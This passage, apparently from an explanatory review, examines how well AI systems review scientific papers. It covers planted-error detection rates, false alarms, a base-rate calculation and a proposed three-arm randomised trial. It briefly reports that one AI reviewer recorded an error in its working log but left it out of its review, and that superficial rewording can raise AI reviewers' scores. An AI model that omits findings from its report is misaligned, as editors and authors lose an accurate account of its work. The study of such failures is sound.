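| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% (best system) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% (best system) |
| Litvak | Psychology | 30% to 71% |
| Hamroun | General science, life sciences and medicine | 17.0% to 60.5% |
| *ProReviewer* | Not specified | 27% (best system) |

The share of errors caught varies a lot by model. When Zubeldia and colleagues requested a referee report with a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Models are also improving fast. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the share of errors found in policy-evaluation papers rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months.

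Researchers also decide how hard the errors are to find. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made the test harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. A detection rate of 71% therefore means little by itself, but a difference between two reviewers' rates on the same altered papers can be very informative.

An AI reviewer can also find an error without reporting it. In some of the cases where the *ProReviewer* system failed, it had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) found that adding an explicit search for errors made AI reviews more critical and tied their criticisms to identifiable problems. An ordinary request for a review may therefore not use a model's full ability to find mistakes.

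### Ratings against errors found

Zubeldia and colleagues included the Stanford reviewer in their astrophysics test, which allows a rough comparison with the H-Max scores in *ScholarPeer*. The Stanford reviewer scored well above single calls to Claude and Gemini on H-Max. It also found more of the planted errors in the astrophysics test (40.7%, compared with 36.7% for Claude and 11.9% for Gemini), although its lead over Claude could easily be chance. Small models trained on existing reviews had the lowest H-Max scores, and the two included in the astrophysics test found almost none of the errors.

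Ratings and planted-error tests broadly agree about which reviewers are weak. They are less useful for ranking the strong ones, because a 978-line prompt alone raised Claude's score from 36.7% to 53.3%, well above the Stanford reviewer's. The two studies used different papers and some different model versions, and nobody has yet applied both measures to the same reviews.

### False alarms

A reviewer could find nearly all the planted errors by listing every fault a clinical trial can have. Neither news report on Brian and colleagues' study gives a false-alarm rate, so the 96% may have come with many unfounded complaints or very few. In Litvak's test, the systems that found more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 errors, while the weakest system, Reviewer3, made 125 comments and found 30. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right.

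Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false positives by having the AI reviewers assess unaltered copies of the same papers. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. But a model picked out the clear claims of error from the reviews and left out anything open to interpretation, so an unreasonable demand for more experiments would not have counted as a false positive.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when the error is rare. Suppose 10% of papers have leaked test data, and an AI reviewer detects 96% of the leaks but also reports a leak in 10% of sound papers. The share of its warnings that are right is

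(0.1 × 0.96) / (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 52%.

If a false warning does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, 75% of warnings must be correct to break even. Fewer of these warnings are correct, so they do more harm than good. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, 84% of them would be correct.

In Hamroun's study, 605 of 800 AI reviews (75.6%) of published articles without planted flaws recommended major revision or rejection, with rates for individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun treats this as low specificity, meaning that the models failed to pass sound papers. That may be too harsh, since published papers have real weaknesses and a new human reviewer might also ask for changes. But a model that always recommends major revision doesn't help an editor tell a flawed paper from a sound one. Comparing each model's recommendations for the same article with and without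 planted flaws would directly measure whether the model can distinguish them.

### How much is this like ordinary reviewing?

Li agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the test by Brian and colleagues "has little in common with typical paper review in life sciences". A biologist reviewing a paper often has to decide whether the experiments rule out other explanations and whether the result matters. Researchers who plant errors in a paper to test reviewers can't easily make its result unimportant by changing a sentence.

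Results on ordinary reviews give this objection some support. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 1,404 conference submissions. Eight models pooled together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, whereas the general-purpose models in Litvak's test together missed only 9% of the planted errors. The fields differed, and some of the human criticisms may have been wrong or trivial, but a reviewer can evidently be very good at finding planted errors and still miss much of what experts write about.

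Planted errors are still relevant, though the objection limits what they can show. An interesting question doesn't make a trial's conclusion sound if the trial did not assign patients at random. Human reviewers miss such errors often enough to matter. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which experts overlooked major errors and still recommended acceptance. Researchers can also plant errors closer to those Li has in mind. Hamroun planted field-specific flaws in articles that included life-science papers, and the AI reviewers found far fewer than in the clinical trials. That result is probably the more relevant one for the life sciences.

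The mix of errors in a test is harder to get right. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 95% of statistical mistakes and 30% of omissions. Its overall rate is 62.5% if the test contains equal numbers of each, but 43% if omissions make up four-fifths of the errors, as they might in real papers. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Researchers can't weight the results properly because nobody knows how common each kind of error is in published psychology.

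Tests that use real errors avoid this problem but have others. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested models on papers withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv, and OpenAI's o3 did best. Withdrawn papers contain errors that somebody noticed and took seriously, so the test leaves out errors that everyone missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to search published AI papers for errors. This can find errors that human reviewers missed, but it can't show how many the model also missed.

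### AI feedback for human reviewers

An AI can also comment on a human's review before the authors see it. Li reports that this feedback helped the reviewers in a study by Thakkar and colleagues (2026). He suggests that journals might adopt the practice, although he opposes AI reviews in the standard review process.

This is evidence about a different use of AI. In the notation for added value, it concerns

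V(panel with AI feedback) − V(panel),

while an AI review's added value is V(panel + AI) − V(panel). Feedback such as "explain which comparison is missing" can improve a review even if the AI has found nothing wrong with the paper. An AI that gives such advice well might write poor reviews, and one that finds leaked test data might be bad at advising reviewers. The human reviewer can also ignore bad feedback before it reaches the authors, who would otherwise have to deal with it.

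### Do authors act on the criticisms?

A change made in response to an AI criticism may be a sign that the criticism was useful, but authors usually must answer every comment, and complying is often quicker than arguing. In the invented case, they would certainly fix the typo (V). They might enlarge the error bars to satisfy the reviewer who said they were missing (U). They might resist the criticism about leaked data (T), because accepting it could mean losing their main result. Counting changes would then credit the AI review for V and U but not for T.

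Researchers could have specialists rate each criticism before the authors respond, to separate changes made because a criticism was sound from changes made out of obligation. If authors acted on 80% of the sound criticisms and 70% of the unsound ones, a change would be weak evidence that the criticism behind it was sound. Making responses optional would also help, although authors would still favour easy changes.

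AI reviewers can also give different verdicts on the same excerpt depending on the product and interface used, as Furtmann and Gerard (2026) found in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They recommend evaluating the stated concern instead of assuming that a flaw exists.

Almost no research has tested whether the revised papers are better. Turner sees King and Worthington's study as limited evidence that AI reviews can help authors as much as human ones do, but the study didn't follow the papers through revision. Vats and colleagues compared original and revised papers, but AI systems both made the changes and scored the results.

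A better test would have specialists read both versions without knowing which came first. Even then, a preference for the revision wouldn't show that the AI review helped, because authors who spend another month on a paper usually improve it. Researchers would also need to compare the revision with one made without the AI review.

The readers should be people, because superficial changes can raise an AI reviewer's score. This happened when Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers. The rewriting also increased the similarity of the papers' abstracts and introductions by 6.5%. If authors learned that AI reviewers reward this style, scores could rise across a whole conference with no improvement in the research.

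To test whether an AI reviewer's scores depend on wording rather than content, researchers could make two altered copies of each paper, one reworded with the same content and one with the original wording and a planted error. A robust reviewer would give the reworded copy the same score as the original and the copy with the error a lower score.

### A trial with three arms

To measure added value directly, a journal or conference could randomly assign submissions to three groups:

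- the human panel alone
- the human panel plus an AI review
- the human panel plus one more human review

The panel would write its reviews before anyone saw the additional one. The authors would receive all the reviews together and respond to each under the same rules.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Panel plus AI, against panel alone | What the AI review adds |
| Panel plus human, against panel alone | What another human review adds |
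| Panel plus AI, against panel plus human | Which addition is more useful |

The group that receives another human review matters because any extra review gives authors more to consider. A journal short of referees could reasonably use the AI review if it improved papers as much as the human one. Even if it helped less, it might still be worth having because it costs so little to produce.

The organisers should choose the main outcomes before the trial starts. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Two sensible choices would be the quality of the final paper, as judged by specialists who don't know which group it was in, and the number of serious errors left in it. An AI from the same model family as the AI reviewer shouldn't count the errors, because it would tend to look for the kinds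 that the reviewer had already helped remove.

The analysis has to include rejected papers. If the AI reviews exposed fatal flaws, editors would reject more of the papers that received them, and looking only at published papers would hide part of the benefit or harm. Specialists with more time than an editor could separately judge a sample of the decisions.

The trial would need to be large. For 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² papers, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 takes 174 papers per group, but a difference of 0.1 takes 1,568. The difference between the two kinds of extra review will probably be the smaller one, so it determines the size of the trial. AAAI received enough submissions for this, but it gave every paper an AI review, so it had no control group. The *BMJ* study won't answer the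 question either, because editors make their decisions without the AI reviews, according to the Peer Review Congress abstract.

A good result for one AI review wouldn't justify adding several. Mueller found that individual models agreed with human scores as well as other humans did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

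The trial should also record everyone's hours. A model can review a clinical trial in between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes, according to Гоменюк, but the authors and editor still have to read what it writes. These figures are invented:

| Time per paper | One more human review | AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the review | 5 hours | – |
| Authors' response | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Editor's assessment | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
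| Total | 8¼ hours | 5½ hours |

Here the AI review saves almost three hours overall but takes two more hours of the authors' time. *AI-assisted peer review*, a narrative review, describes the same trade-off in its subtitle as "efficiency for reviewers, burden for authors". For 10,000 submissions, that would be 20,000 extra hours of work for authors, which wouldn't appear in the conference's budget.
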